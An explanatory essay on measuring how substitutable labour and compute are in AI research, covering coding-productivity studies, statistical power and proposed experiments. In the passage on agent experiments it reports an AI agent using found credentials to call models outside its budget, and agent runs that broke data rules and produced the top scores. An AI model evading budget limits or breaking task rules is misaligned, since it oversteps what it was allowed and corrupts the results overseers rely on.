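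In an early test of GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant, developers built a small web server in 55.8% less time. Suppose coding makes up 40% of a team's budget and all of it speeds up by that much. Under Benjamin Jones's formula, the same gain in coding raises the team's total output by a factor of 1.29 if σ is near 0, 1.33 if it is 0.5 and 1.39 if it is 1. If coding became a thousand times as productive, the factors would be 1.7, 2.7 and 16. σ would therefore be much easier to estimate in a study that measured the whole team's output after a very large gain.

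### From written code to released software

*Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) traces such gains through later stages of software development. It covers more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code, and compares each developer who adopted an AI tool with one who had been similarly active a year earlier. The table shows the combined effect of three generations of tools: autocomplete, agents that work alongside the developer and agents that work alone.

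| Stage | Output relative to no AI tools |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 |
| Files changed | 3.9 |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 |
| Pull requests (changes submitted for review) | 2.5 |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 |
| Releases | 1.3 |

Demirer and colleagues fitted a model in which each stage combines the output of the previous stage with further human or AI effort. They estimated a σ of 0.25 between the previous stage's output and the further effort. If both had equal weight, even unlimited output from one stage would raise the output of the next by only 26%.

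Even at σ = 1, only part of a gain passes from one stage to the next, so the decline down the table doesn't by itself show that σ is low. The step from pull requests to projects fits σ = 1 if the earlier stage has a weight of 0.44, and the step from projects to releases does if the weight is 0.65. If every stage has the same weight and σ is below 1, the first stage that AI doesn't help with absorbs most of the gain and later ones absorb proportionally less. The last two rows also fit this pattern, so the estimate of σ depends on the assumed weights.

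Developers might also be putting more into each release, in which case the number of releases understates their output. But Demirer and colleagues found that total use of new apps in the first three months after release did not rise in any of the four app marketplaces they examined, even though the number of new apps rose in three of them. They could not tell whether the extra apps were low quality or people hadn't discovered them yet.

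With σ = 0.25 and 90% of tasks automated, the ceiling in Tadepalli's formula would be about 22 instead of 370. That is only a rough guide, since checking and releasing an app is very different from interpreting an experiment. There is no comparable study of a research laboratory. A much-cited 2024 paper on an AI tool in a materials laboratory appeared to be one, but MIT disowned it in 2025, saying it had no confidence in the data.

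### Company-wide figures

At Anthropic, the gains also shrink between code and results. Cunningham and colleagues cite company figures showing that the lines of code each engineer merged per day rose about eightfold between 2024 and the second quarter of 2026. In a survey published alongside Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, Anthropic's staff estimated that AI made them about four times as productive. METR found that the company's overall rate of progress had doubled. Google DeepMind reported in October 2026 that it had seen no significant speed-up in its own progress, although AI wrote most of its code.

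Anthropic's numbers can't be used to calculate σ without knowing coding's original share of the work. If coding became eight times as productive and research twice as fast, Amdahl's law (σ = 0) fits if that share was 57%, σ = 0.5 fits if it was 45%, and σ = 1 fits if it was a third. Anthropic has sorted its research and development work into 378 categories, weighted by staff time, but Tadepalli notes that it has published only totals, not the list of tasks or the ratings for each. Even that list might not be enough, because the calculation requires the shares from before AI changed the work.

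### Other reasons for a small effect

Large gains in coding may bring smaller gains in results because tasks are complementary, but the coding gains may also be overstated. Lines of code are a poor measure of useful work, since an agent can write a long program where a person would write a short one. Self-reports are also unreliable. The developers in METR's trial believed AI had made them 20% faster when it had made them 19% slower. A METR survey of technical workers found self-reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times, well below Anthropic's figure.

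The extra work may also be lower in quality or less valuable. *AI IDEs or Autonomous Agents?* (2026) examined software projects that adopted coding agents. Commits rose by 36% in projects that had not used AI coding tools before, but by a statistically insignificant 3% in those that had. The code became 35% more complex in the first group and 43% more complex in the second, which could slow down everyone who maintains it. People also do their most valuable tasks first, so the tasks they add when work becomes faster tend to matter less. Output would then rise by less than the amount of work, even if every stage were fully automated.

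Companies also need time to adapt. Imas describes a "J-curve", in which measured productivity falls at first, while staff learn and reorganise, and rises later. In a study he summarises of more than 12,000 European firms, AI raised labour productivity by 4% on average, and the gain was 5.9 percentage points larger for each additional percentage point that firms spent on training. Early figures may therefore make tasks look more complementary than they will prove to be, as in Davidson's argument about reorganisation.

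AI could also add a great deal of research effort without visibly speeding up progress, because ideas get harder to find. A shortage of experimental compute could also hide AI's contribution. Google DeepMind's result is therefore compatible with either a large contribution from AI or almost none.

### Is AI's help enough for acceleration?

Cunningham and colleagues ask how much research effort rises when AI becomes slightly more capable, and whether that rise is enough to make progress accelerate without more people or chips. They do this without specifying how the tasks fit together. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many test results into one score.

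Across existing models, one point on the index corresponds to roughly 15% more training compute. Cunningham and colleagues assume that 15% better algorithms also add one point. They put the returns to research at about 1, so making algorithms 15% better takes about 15% more research effort. Progress therefore accelerates if an extra point raises research effort by more than 15%.

To estimate the actual figure, they compared Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025 along with its coding agent, with Claude Opus 4.8, which scores 16 points higher. They assumed that AI gave engineers no clear uplift at the start and a fourfold uplift at the end, based on an estimate from Anthropic's staff. A fourfold increase over 16 points is about 9% per point. This is below the 15% needed for self-sustaining acceleration, so they conclude that AI's contribution is not yet strong enough,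 though it appears to be growing.

The 9% is probably too high as an average, because Cunningham and colleagues themselves think the fourfold uplift is very likely an overestimate, and because staff are only one input to research. If labour accounts for a third of research spending and the elasticity between labour and compute is 1, making labour four times as productive raises research effort by a factor of 1.6. That is about 3% per point. With an elasticity of 0.5, it is about 2% per point.

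The threshold is just as uncertain. Ho now estimates that algorithms become ten times as efficient each year, rather than three times. If that is right, the threshold falls to about 7%, and the original 9% would be enough for acceleration but the 3% would not.

An average over 16 points also hides any recent change. Cunningham and colleagues expect each step in capability to add more to research than the one before, just as the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 added more than the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2. If the whole fourfold uplift came from the last eight points, each of those points raised productivity by 19%. That is above even the original threshold, provided staff productivity is a fair measure of research effort.

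## Why the existing studies have too little statistical power

Each side of the debate over AI research can cite an estimate that supports it. A third view, based mostly on arithmetic, is that the available data could not have settled the question, whichever side is right.

Statistical power is the chance that a study detects an effect of a given size if the effect exists. It depends on the effect's size relative to the standard error. Researchers usually call a result statistically significant if the estimate is at least 1.96 standard errors from the value they are testing, and they aim for 80% power. That requires the true value to be 2.8 standard errors from the tested one (Gelman and Carlin, 2014, *Beyond Power Calculations*). The extra 0.84 is a margin for random error, which moves the estimate toward the tested value by more than that in only one sample out of five. If the true value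 is two standard errors away, power is about 50%, and at one standard error it is 17%.

The test here is whether σ differs from 1, whereas most studies test whether an effect differs from zero. The true value of σ may be quite close to 1.

### Measuring a curve

Doubling a team's labour and measuring its output mainly reveals labour's weight in the CES function. The elasticity of substitution affects how the relation between labour and output curves, but over a short range that curve is almost straight. The table shows output with equal weights and fixed capital, where output starts at 1.

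| σ | Twice the labour | 10 times the labour | 100 times the labour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 1.33 | 1.8 | 2.0 |
| 0.71 | 1.38 | 2.4 | 3.9 |
| 0.83 | 1.40 | 2.8 | 6.0 |
| 1 | 1.41 | 3.2 | 10 |
| 2.58 | 1.47 | 4.6 | 35 |

After labour doubles, output is only about 1% lower at σ = 0.83 than at σ = 1. If output varies randomly by 20% across otherwise identical teams, even an experimenter who already knew labour's weight would need about 4,400 teams with doubled labour and 4,400 without it to distinguish the two values with 80% power. With ten times the labour, 36 teams in each group would be enough, and with a hundred times, 3 would. Not knowing the weight makes the problem worse, because doubling labour gives the same output when σ is 1 and labour's weight is 0.483 as when σ is 0.83 and the weight is 0.5.

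Economists met this problem in the 1960s. Nerlove (1967), in *Recent Empirical Studies of the CES and Related Production Functions*, discusses an approximation by Richard Nelson for the growth of output:

g_Y ≈ g_A + b × g_L + (1 − b) × g_K + ½ × b × (1 − b) × ρ × (g_K − g_L)²

Here b is labour's share of output, and g_A, g_L and g_K are the growth rates of technology, labour and capital. The elasticity, σ, appears only in the last term, which is zero if labour and capital grow at the same rate. Between 1947 and 1960, America's capital stock grew about 3% a year faster than its labour force. With b at two-thirds, a σ of 0.5 instead of 1 would have lowered economic growth by 0.01 percentage points a year. Nelson concluded that the elasticity hardly mattered for periods like this one. Nerlove replied that it could matter much more over long periods, or when one input grows far faster than the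 other.

Inputs at AI companies grow at very different rates, but the value of σ still has only a small effect on research effort in any one year. OpenAI's compute grew about 3.7-fold a year between 2022 and 2025, and its staff 2.3-fold. If compute has a weight of two-thirds and σ is 1, research effort roughly tripled each year. With a σ of 0.5, research effort would have been about 3% lower after one year and 22% lower after three. Nobody can measure progress in AI software accurately enough to detect such differences, since Ho's estimates have ranged from 3-fold to 10-fold a year.

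Besiroglu and colleagues' study of computer vision depended on the same kind of curvature term. Given their estimates of how progress responds to compute and talent, a team whose ratio of compute to talent is out of balance by a factor of ten would progress only about 5% more slowly at ρ = −0.4 than at σ = 1. A difference that small is hard to detect in 136 published results.

### Four companies and 27 observations

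Whitfill and Wu study what companies buy, so they don't need to measure research output. But they also have little data, with 27 firm-years (one company in one year) from four companies. They report two kinds of standard error. One allows for correlation between a company's figures in different years. The other is larger and comes from Monte Carlo simulations, and the intervals below are based on it.

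| Version | σ | Monte Carlo standard error | Ordinary 95% interval | Interval allowing for only four companies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total compute | 2.58 | 0.66 | 1.3 to 3.9 | 0.5 to 4.7 |
| Frontier experiments | −0.10 | 0.42 | −0.9 to 0.7 | −1.4 to 1.2 |

The ordinary intervals extend 1.96 standard errors to either side of each estimate, which is right for a large number of independent observations. But four companies provide only four independent histories. The usual remedy is to take the multiplier from a t-distribution with three degrees of freedom, one fewer than the number of companies, which raises it from 1.96 to 3.18. Both intervals then contain 1, and they overlap between 0.5 and 1.2, so any elasticity in that range is compatible with either version.

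This result depends on both adjustments. With the smaller standard errors and the multiplier of 3.18, the intervals run from 1.5 to 3.7 and from −0.7 to 0.5, so neither contains 1. But the smaller standard errors leave out the guesswork about pay and chips, and they tend to be too small when there are few companies. Most of the observations also come from just two of the four companies, DeepMind and OpenAI. For DeepMind alone, which has the best pay data, the ordinary Monte Carlo interval for total compute already contains 1, running from 0.7 to 3.9. It also contains 1 when the data are limited to the years from 2020, running from 0.2 to 2.7.

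The amount of data needed to distinguish the elasticity from 1 depends on its true value. The next table shows this amount for several values, based on the smaller of the two Monte Carlo errors, 0.42.

| True σ | Standard error needed for 80% power | Power with the present data | Independent firm-years needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.18 | 22% | 150 |
| 0.71 | 0.10 | 11% | 440 |
| 0.83 | 0.06 | 7% | 1,300 |
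| 0.91 | 0.03 | 6% | 4,600 |

If σ is 0.83, the low end of Davidson's most likely range, a test on the present data would detect the difference from 1 only 7% of the time. A test that ignored the data and reported a difference at random 5% of the time would do almost as well. With the larger error of 0.66, the numbers in the last column are about two and a half times as high.

The calculation assumes that each new firm-year is independent of the others, is measured as accurately as the existing ones, and adds as much variation in relative prices, so the standard error falls with the square root of the number of observations. But firm-years are not independent, because most of a company's chips and staff carry over from one year to the next, so the number needed is higher than calculated. Even if they were independent, 1,300 firm-years would require eleven years of data from each of about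 120 companies.

Better records would help more than data on more companies. If accurate accounts replaced the guesswork and reduced the error for frontier experiments to 0.18, the smaller figure that Whitfill and Wu report, about 230 firm-years would be enough.

Their estimate of 0.89, which adjusts the price of compute for better algorithms, looks much more precise, with a Monte Carlo error of 0.12. But much of that precision comes from the adjustment, which widens the spread of prices and so lowers the standard error of the slope. The standard error does not account for the possibility that the assumed rate of algorithmic progress is wrong.

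### Why interactions need larger samples

Comparing teams can also reveal complementarity. If σ is below 1 and doubling both inputs doubles output, extra people raise output by a larger percentage in teams that also have extra equipment than in teams that don't. Statisticians call the difference between these two effects an interaction, and their average the main effect of extra people.

*You need 16 times the sample size to estimate an interaction* (2023) explains Andrew Gelman's rule of thumb. Suppose N teams are split into four equal groups, with extra people, extra equipment, both or neither, and output has a standard deviation of s within each group. The main effect of extra people compares one half of the teams with the other, so its standard error is 2s/√N. The interaction is a difference between two differences, each based on half as many teams, so its standard error is 4s/√N. If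 the interaction is also half as large as the main effect, it is four times smaller relative to its standard error, and estimating it with the same relative precision takes 4² = 16 times as many teams. A study with 80% power to detect the main effect has only 10% power to detect such an interaction.

The second step is an assumption. If the interaction is instead as large as the main effect, the factor falls to 4. For σ, the CES function gives the size of the interaction directly. With equal weights and output measured in logarithms, it implies these factors:

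| σ | Inputs doubled | Inputs multiplied by 10 | Inputs multiplied by 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 35 | 4 | 2 |
| 0.71 | 210 | 20 | 6 |
| 0.83 | 830 | 77 | 20 |

Gelman's factor of 16 is therefore far too low for a study that only doubles people and equipment. A study just large enough to show that extra researchers help would have to be 35 times as large to detect even a σ of 0.5.

The interaction in Waldinger's data on German universities was significant in only one of four post-war years, so it could easily be chance. If there were no interaction and the four tests were independent, at least one would still be significant about 19% of the time.

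### How weak studies exaggerate

Low power also makes the significant results less trustworthy. If the standard error is large, only an extreme estimate can reach significance, so the estimates that do are usually too extreme. Gelman and Carlin call the average overstatement the exaggeration ratio. It is only 1.12 when power is 80%, but rises steeply once power falls below 50%.

Their main example is a study of 2,972 Americans, which found that the most attractive parents were 8 percentage points more likely than others to have a girl as their first child. The difference was statistically significant, but earlier research had found that even large influences on the sex ratio, such as famine, shift it by no more than about 3 points. If the true difference were 1 point, a study of this size would find a significant result 6% of the time. Those significant results would overstate the difference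 by a factor of eight on average, and 19% of them would have the wrong sign.

The same calculation applies to the elasticity in AI research. With a standard error of 0.42, an estimate differs significantly from 1 only if it is below 0.18 or above 1.82. If the true σ is 0.83, the significant estimates are on average about six times as far from 1 as the true value is, and roughly one in eight of them wrongly suggests that labour and compute are substitutes. With the larger standard error of 0.66, an estimate is significant only if it is below −0.29 or above 2.29.

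Whitfill and Wu's two estimates of the elasticity of substitution, −0.10 and 2.58, both differ significantly from 1. But with so little statistical power, any significant estimate would have been about as far from 1. Their distance from 1 is therefore poor evidence that labour and compute are very strong complements or very strong substitutes. The estimates may not be exaggerated, though, because the true elasticity could be extreme.

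*Rethinking Type S and Type M Errors* argues that the exaggeration ratio is less useful than its supporters think, and recommends alternatives such as the critical effect size, which is the smallest effect that would be statistically significant. The critical effect size for the total-compute version is the 2.29 given above, and it leads to the same conclusion.

Low power is common in economics. In *The power of bias in economics research*, Ioannidis, Stanley and Doucouliagos (2016) collected 64,076 estimates from more than 6,700 studies in 159 areas. They used the average result in each area to approximate the true effect, then checked whether each study's standard error was small enough to detect it. Median power was 18% or less. Nearly 80% of the reported effects were exaggerated, typically by a factor of two, and about a third by a factor of four or more. In *Selective and (mis)leading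 economics journals*, Askarov, Doucouliagos and colleagues (2024) found a median power of only 7% in 31 leading journals.

Researchers disagree about how damaging low power is. *Credibility in Economics*, a reanalysis of Askarov and colleagues' full database, reports mean power of about 27% and estimates that roughly 70% of the significant results would replicate. If that is right, the main problem with low power is that researchers miss real effects, which pooling many weak studies can recover. Gechert and colleagues could pool 121 studies of the wider economy, but there is only one study of labour and experimental compute.

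### Errors that more data cannot cure

A larger sample increases power by reducing random error, but it does not reduce bias. Suppose the true σ is 0.5 but technological change pushes the estimate up to 0.9. With today's standard error of 0.42, the 95% confidence interval runs from 0.1 to 1.7, which includes the true value. With 1,300 firm-years, it runs from 0.78 to 1.02, so we would wrongly rule out 0.5 despite the more precise estimate.

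Nerlove found that slight changes in the period or the definitions produced drastically different elasticities, and some of the differences were far too large to be random. Phoebus Dhrymes used data on American states in 1957 to estimate σ for each industry in two ways. For primary metals, he got 0.10 (standard error 0.06) from differences in wages and 0.97 (standard error 0.14) from differences in the return on capital. At least one of these estimates must be badly wrong despite its small standard error.

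Steady trends are one source of bias in the AI company data. If compute per employee doubles every year and wages rise by 31% a year relative to the price of chips, regressing compute per employee on relative wages gives a σ of about 2.6, even if companies bought the chips for reasons unrelated to relative wages. Ten more years of the same trends would shrink the standard error without showing whether the change in relative wages caused the growth in compute. Whitfill and Wu warn that growth in training compute explains much of the variation in their data. Removing the trends that all companies share would leave little variation to study.

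Unobserved technological change is harder to deal with. The CES function shows why data over time cannot separate it from σ, as Diamond, McFadden and Rodriguez proved in *Measurement of the Elasticity of Factor Substitution and Bias of Technical Change*. Each year, an economist observes output Y, the quantities K and L, and capital's share of spending, s, but not E_K and E_L, the effectiveness of each unit. For any σ other than 1, the economist can choose

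E_K = (Y/K) × (s/α)^(1/ρ)

E_L = (Y/L) × ((1 − s)/(1 − α))^(1/ρ)

and the function fits that year perfectly. The next year brings new observations, but also a new E_K and E_L, so a longer series never rules out any value of σ.

For example, suppose compute per researcher rises tenfold and compute's share of the budget rises from a half to two-thirds. If the effectiveness of researchers relative to chips hasn't changed, σ is 1.4. If better tools made researchers 2.5 times as effective relative to chips, σ is 2. If they made researchers 20 times as effective, σ is 0.5.

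Economists can avoid this result by making assumptions about technology, for instance that it improves at a steady rate. *Identifying the Elasticity of Substitution with Biased Technical Change* uses simulations to find conditions under which σ can be recovered. Estimating the production function together with the equations for cost minimisation works better than estimating one equation alone. Whitfill and Wu use a single equation, and the joint method would require a measure of each company's research output. The assumption of steady improvement is also doubtful for a period that began before the Transformer and ended with AI coding assistants.

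A further bias arises because companies choose their own inputs. *An Empirical Framework for Testing Theories About Complimentarity in Organizational Design* (Athey and Stern, 1998) studies firms that know more about their opportunities than economists do. A company with unusually promising research ideas may hire more people and buy more chips. Its high output then appears to come from combining the two, even if each would have been just as valuable without the other. The direction of the bias depends on whether the inputs are complements and on how their unobserved benefits are related.

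Athey and Stern also show that several common methods can be biased in the same direction, so agreement between them is weak confirmation. Whitfill and Wu's checks have a similar limitation. When they drop a year or a company from the data, the remaining companies are still making the same kind of choices, so any bias from those choices would remain.

Solving this problem requires variation in prices or inputs that is unrelated to these unobserved benefits. Whitfill and Wu tried to find it in local wages. In the frontier version, however, local wages predict relative prices only weakly once training compute is taken into account. The first-stage F-statistic, the usual measure of this strength, is 9.9, just below the customary minimum of 10. A larger sample of company budgets would not supply better variation, which depends on how researchers design the study.

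### Why an inconclusive result supports neither side

Readers can easily mistake a result that fails to exclude σ = 1 for evidence that σ is 1, or that no ceiling exists. They can just as easily cite only the estimate that fits their argument. Tadepalli, for instance, cites Whitfill and Wu for the possibility that experimental compute strongly complements research labour, but Whitfill and Wu also estimated strong substitution.

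The two versions of the estimate favour different values of σ, and neither does so strongly. With the allowance for four companies, the frontier estimate is about twice as likely if σ is 0.71 as if it is 1. The total-compute estimate is about 1.6 times as likely if σ is 1 as if it is 0.71. Someone who starts out thinking the two values equally probable should put 68% on 0.71 after accepting the frontier version, or 38% after accepting the total-compute version. The versions differ on whether research needs more experimental compute as training runs grow, which Cunningham and colleagues consider unclear.

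Gelman and Carlin warn that researchers often calculate power after the fact to explain away results they dislike. Someone who dismisses the estimate of −0.10 because it comes from four companies has to dismiss the estimate of 2.58 for the same reason.

These data do provide some evidence about σ. It is unlikely to be below 0.5 if the total-compute version is right and its biases are small, and unlikely to be above 1.2 if the frontier version is right. An inconclusive study also doesn't make complements and substitutes equally probable. Someone who expected a σ of about 0.5 because of the evidence from factories has little reason to change that estimate, but it still rests on the factory evidence.

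## Experiments and company records that could measure the elasticity

AI companies choose how many people to hire and how many chips to buy, so their budgets reflect both the effect of each input and the companies' reasons for wanting it. An experiment that sets the inputs avoids this problem. Cunningham and colleagues suggest giving research teams random amounts of labour and experimental compute, which would be expensive. The same experiment would be cheaper with AI labour in place of people, and it would be cheaper still to ask managers how much faster they would progress with more of each input.

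### Random budgets for research teams

In the most informative version, a company randomly assigns its teams to four groups. Teams in the first group keep their usual staff and chips, those in the second get ten times the staff, those in the third get ten times the chips, and those in the fourth get ten times both. The estimate of σ comes from the interaction between staff and chips, which is how much the effect of adding chips depends on the number of staff.

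Ho and Whitfill suggest a simpler experiment that randomly varies researchers' compute budgets and leaves staff unchanged. Two budget sizes would show how much compute matters, but not σ. Three or more would show how quickly the returns to compute diminish, which depends on σ. But returns also diminish when a project runs out of easy improvements, and an experiment that varies only one input can't separate this effect from that of σ.

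Even the full lottery could give misleading results. An experiment of a few months ends before teams have reorganised, and fixing each team's resources stops the company from moving people to projects that need fewer chips. Both problems make labour and compute look more complementary than they are for the company as a whole. Teams also share code and findings, so discoveries by the larger teams help the smaller ones and shrink the measured differences between them.

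### How many teams it would take

Suppose the logarithm of output varies between teams with a standard deviation s of 0.5, so a team one standard deviation above the middle produces 1.65 times as much as a typical one. Suppose also that the company knows labour and compute have equal cost shares. It then needs only two groups, one with extra labour and one without.

With n teams in each group, the standard error of the difference between the group averages is s√(2/n). For 80% power, the gap between the outcomes at σ = 0.71 and σ = 1 has to be 2.8 standard errors, which gives

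n = 2 × (2.8 × s / gap)²

Doubling labour raises log output by 0.3466 if σ is 1 and by 0.3226 if σ is 0.71. The gap is 0.0240, so

n = 2 × (1.4 / 0.0240)² ≈ 6,800

A tenfold increase in labour raises log output by 1.151 if σ is 1 and by 0.895 if σ is 0.71. The gap is now 0.256, so

n = 2 × (1.4 / 0.256)² ≈ 60

Two groups are no longer enough if the shares are unknown. Tenfold labour multiplies output by 2.45 at σ = 0.71 with equal weights, but also at σ = 1 if labour's weight is 0.39. A third group with tenfold compute would help, because its output would rise 2.45-fold in the first case and 4.1-fold in the second. But that comparison assumes that ten times as much of both inputs yields ten times the output. If teams duplicate each other's work, output might rise only sixfold, and then σ = 1 would also fit a 2.45-fold gain from each input.

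The fourth group, with ten times both, resolves this. Its output rises about sixfold if σ = 1, the product of the two separate gains (2.45 × 2.45), and tenfold if σ = 0.71 and no work is duplicated. The difference in log output is 0.512, and because the comparison uses four averages, its standard error is 2s/√n. Detecting the difference takes 30 teams per group, or 120 in total, the same as in the two-group experiment with known shares. If duplicated work halved every gain in log output, the company would need four times as many teams.

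The main obstacle is team size. Half of the 120 teams need ten times as many people as the other half, so the experiment requires 660 researchers even if each small team has only one person.

### A four-group experiment in Tanzanian schools

Economists have run this kind of experiment outside AI. In *Inputs, Incentives, and Complementarities in Education*, Mbiti, Muralidharan and colleagues (2019) studied 350 Tanzanian schools. They randomly assigned 70 schools to grants, 70 to teacher bonuses based on pupils' test results, 70 to both and 140 to neither. After two years, the grants alone had not raised test scores, and there was some evidence that the bonuses alone had. Scores in schools with both rose by significantly more than the sum of the two separate effects.

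The experiment shows that a few hundred units can be enough to detect a strong interaction, but the same analysis would not measure σ in a research laboratory, because it compares the combined gain with the sum of the separate gains. In a CES function where doubling both inputs doubles output, the combined gain exceeds that sum even when the inputs are substitutes. At σ = 2 with equal weights, doubling either input adds 46% to output, while doubling both adds 100%. To measure σ, researchers have to express the gains as ratios and compare the combined ratio with the product of the separate ones. Test scores don't allow this because they have no natural zero. The amount of training compute that a discovery saves would be a better measure of output.

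Muralidharan, Romero and Wüthrich (2025), in *Factorial Designs, Model Selection, and (Incorrect) Inference in Randomized Experiments*, reviewed 27 experiments with several treatments from leading economics journals and found that 19 had left the interactions between treatments out of the analysis. When they included the interactions, more than half of the results they re-analysed lost statistical significance. They advise researchers who care mainly about the separate effects not to have a group that receives the treatments together, but an experiment to measure σ needs that group.

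### AI agents in place of people

AI agents are far cheaper than 660 researchers, and an experimenter can multiply their number by a hundred almost as easily as by two. *RSIGym* (Meng, Du and colleagues, 2026) offers a possible setting, in which an AI agent tries to improve a small language model by changing its training data, its training settings or the software around it. The agent pays for training and other services from a budget that the experimenters set, usually $500. The cost of running the agent is separate, so an experimenter could vary labour and compute independently. With 30 runs in each of four groups, two with budgets of $500 per run and two with $5,000, the services would cost at most $330,000.

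Meng and colleagues have already doubled the budget for two agents on two benchmarks. Three of the four scores rose, two of them by less than 3 percentage points, and the fourth fell by 6 points. They ran each combination only once, so any of these changes could be due to chance. No run used its whole budget, so doubling the limit may not have doubled the input.

Several other features would need to change. The budget also pays for advanced models that write training data, which is closer to labour than to experimental compute. Scores cannot exceed 100%, and one agent had already raised the small model's score on a mathematics test from 32% to 98%. Near that limit, the combined group has little room to do better than the others, which would make the inputs look like substitutes. Agents can also evade the budget. In one run, Claude Opus 5 found credentials that let it call other models without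 the calls counting against its budget, and Meng and colleagues stopped it after 15 calls.

*Towards a new paradigm of scientific discovery with socialized artificial intelligence* (2026) recommends counting model calls, chip time and expert attention separately, fixing the budget levels in advance, and using the same tasks at every level. This last step reduces random error, because a hard task then lowers output in all four groups.

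In *Identical Runs, Different Results*, Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka (2026) had agents improve a program that predicts flight delays. Results typically varied more between repeated runs of the same agent and model than between the averages of the six combinations tested. Distinguishing between agents would have taken roughly 39 to 113 runs of each. An experiment on σ should therefore start with a pilot to measure the variation between runs, s, because the number of runs needed rises with the square of s.

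Rule-breaking could distort the results further. In the same study, 10 of 312 runs broke the rules on using data, and these included the seven highest scores. At that rate, a group of ten agents has a 28% chance of including at least one rule-breaker. If each group submits its best result, larger groups will submit invalid results more often, which will look like returns to labour.

### What counts as more labour or more compute

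The value of extra agents depends on whether they work independently or in teams. In *Test-Time Compute Scales Better with Parallel Agent Teams* (2026), 20 agents working independently achieved 60% to 94% of the gain from about 100. Between 10 and 20 agents, each extra agent raised the score by 0.64% when they worked independently and by 1.27% when they worked in teams.

Duplicated work and a shortage of chips would affect the results of the four-group experiment differently. If σ is 1, duplication reduces the gain from extra agents by the same factor at every level of compute. Complementarity reduces the gain more where compute is scarce.

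Current studies of agents usually leave out the groups that would reveal this difference. *AIRA_2* (2026) tested a system on 30 data-science competitions with one, four and eight agents, each with its own chip. After 24 hours, its average percentile rank against the human competitors was 56.8 with one agent, 71.2 with four and 71.8 with eight. Labour and compute increased in proportion, so these figures measure the return to more of both. Learning about σ would also require a run with eight agents sharing one chip and another with one agent using eight chips.

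"Ten times the compute" is also ambiguous, because it could mean a larger cluster or a longer run. Jaffe and Sherburn point out that a longer run allows more rounds of learning from results, while a larger cluster only allows more experiments in each round. The debate over AI research is about progress per year, so the group with extra compute should get ten times the chips for the same length of time.

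An experiment with wasteful agents would also overstate how well thinking replaces compute. *ComputeWise* (Pakhomov, Pakhomova and colleagues, 2026) asked Claude Opus 5.5 to choose among nine methods for training a language model. Within half an hour, the results showed that eight of them could not meet the stated requirements. But Opus ran all 50 available trials to the end, which took 19 hours instead of the 4 that a careful schedule would have taken. The agent's own work cost about $2, and the chips cost about $520.

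Across eight models, only 52% of chip time went into work needed for the answer. A program that made the agents plan ahead and stopped unnecessary runs removed over 80% of the excess time in tests with five models. A little extra thinking therefore replaces a lot of compute at first, but more thinking saves little once the schedule is close to the best possible. A company whose researchers already stop hopeless runs would gain much less.

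Pakhomov and colleagues ran hundreds of these tests without real chips by using a simulator that returns the recorded results of past training runs. This makes large samples practical, but the simulator has results only for experiments that someone has already run. The tests can therefore measure how well agents choose among known experiments, but not how well they invent new ones.

*PrimeScientist* (2026) also suggests that planning can replace trials. With the same budget of model tokens (the units of text a model reads and writes), an agent that planned more did about as well as another system or better on six tasks, making 112 research attempts compared with the other system's 158. The experiment fixed the number of tokens rather than the chip time, so it doesn't show how much experimental compute the planning saved.

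We could infer little about frontier laboratories from even a well-designed experiment of this kind. The agents in RSIGym fine-tune models that are tiny by the standards of leading companies, and they work towards a known score. They never have to decide whether a result from a small trial justifies an expensive large one. If frontier experiments are the scarce input, the shortage will not show up in an environment that has none. Agents also have weaknesses, such as poor judgement of ambiguous results, so extra copies might add little even with unlimited chips. Repeating the experiment with each new generation of agents would show whether the estimate of σ reflects research in general or the failings of one model.

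### Testing small results at large scale

Ho and Whitfill propose a separate experiment to test whether algorithms that work in small training runs also work in large ones. If they usually do, researchers can replace most frontier experiments with cheap small runs. Ho and Whitfill acknowledge that the main difficulty is testing at frontier scale, which requires a training run that few organisations can afford.

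AI companies could look through the trials they have already run and find, for each major advance, the smallest one in which its benefit was clear. They could then check whether this minimum size has grown along with their largest training runs. If it has, Whitfill and Wu's frontier version describes research better than their total-compute version, but if it has stayed the same, the total-compute version is the better description.

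Companies enlarge the trials that went well, though, so their archives rarely show whether a method that failed in a small trial would have succeeded in a large one. To find out, they would have to run some apparent failures, preferably chosen at random, at larger scale.

### Asking managers

The cheapest option is a survey. Cunningham and colleagues propose asking managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or twice as much of both. Earlier interviews asked mainly about labour. Asking the same person all three questions allows the four-group comparison without an experiment.

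Suppose a manager expects to work 1.3 times as fast with twice the staff and 1.5 times as fast with twice the compute. The product is 1.95, so an answer of 2.1 for doubling both would imply complements, and 1.8 would imply substitutes. Few people can judge hypothetical speed-ups that finely. With equal weights on the two inputs, doubling one makes work 1.33 times as fast if σ is 0.5 and 1.46 times as fast if σ is 2, so an answer of "about 40% faster" gives almost no information about σ.

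Questions about ten times the staff or compute would separate the possibilities better, since the answer would range from 1.8 to 4.3, but managers have no experience of such a change. Their answers also depend on the period they have in mind, so the survey should ask separately about the next three months and the next two years. Managers competing for chips have a reason to exaggerate how much more chips would help, and averaging more answers would not remove this bias because most of them share it.

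Cunningham and colleagues' research plans include surveys and field experiments inside frontier AI companies, and they say they are pursuing some of those plans.

### The most useful company records

Companies could also publish records they probably already keep. The table shows what each would replace.

| Yearly record | What researchers use now | What it would improve |
|---|---|---|
| Spending on experiments, final training runs, data and staff | Press reports and a few company filings | The weights on labour and compute, and the measure of research compute |
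| Staff by role and seniority | Total headcount | The measure of research labour |
| Number of experiments by size | Almost nothing | Whether useful trials grow with the largest training runs |
| Inference compute used for research | Almost nothing | The measure of AI labour |
| Prices paid for chips, and researchers' total pay | Rental rates, job adverts and salary websites | The relative price of labour and compute |
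| Training compute of released models | Uncertain estimates since 2024 | The measure of algorithmic progress |

Data on the number of experiments a company runs at each size would probably help most, because it would replace Whitfill and Wu's assumption that the ratio of research to training compute is constant. An index starting at 100 would be enough, and it would not reveal how much compute the company has.

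Data on total research spending would be less useful without prices. Cunningham and colleagues note that no standard price index suits AI research, because compute gets cheaper quickly while wages don't. They suggest that companies publish their own index along with their spending.

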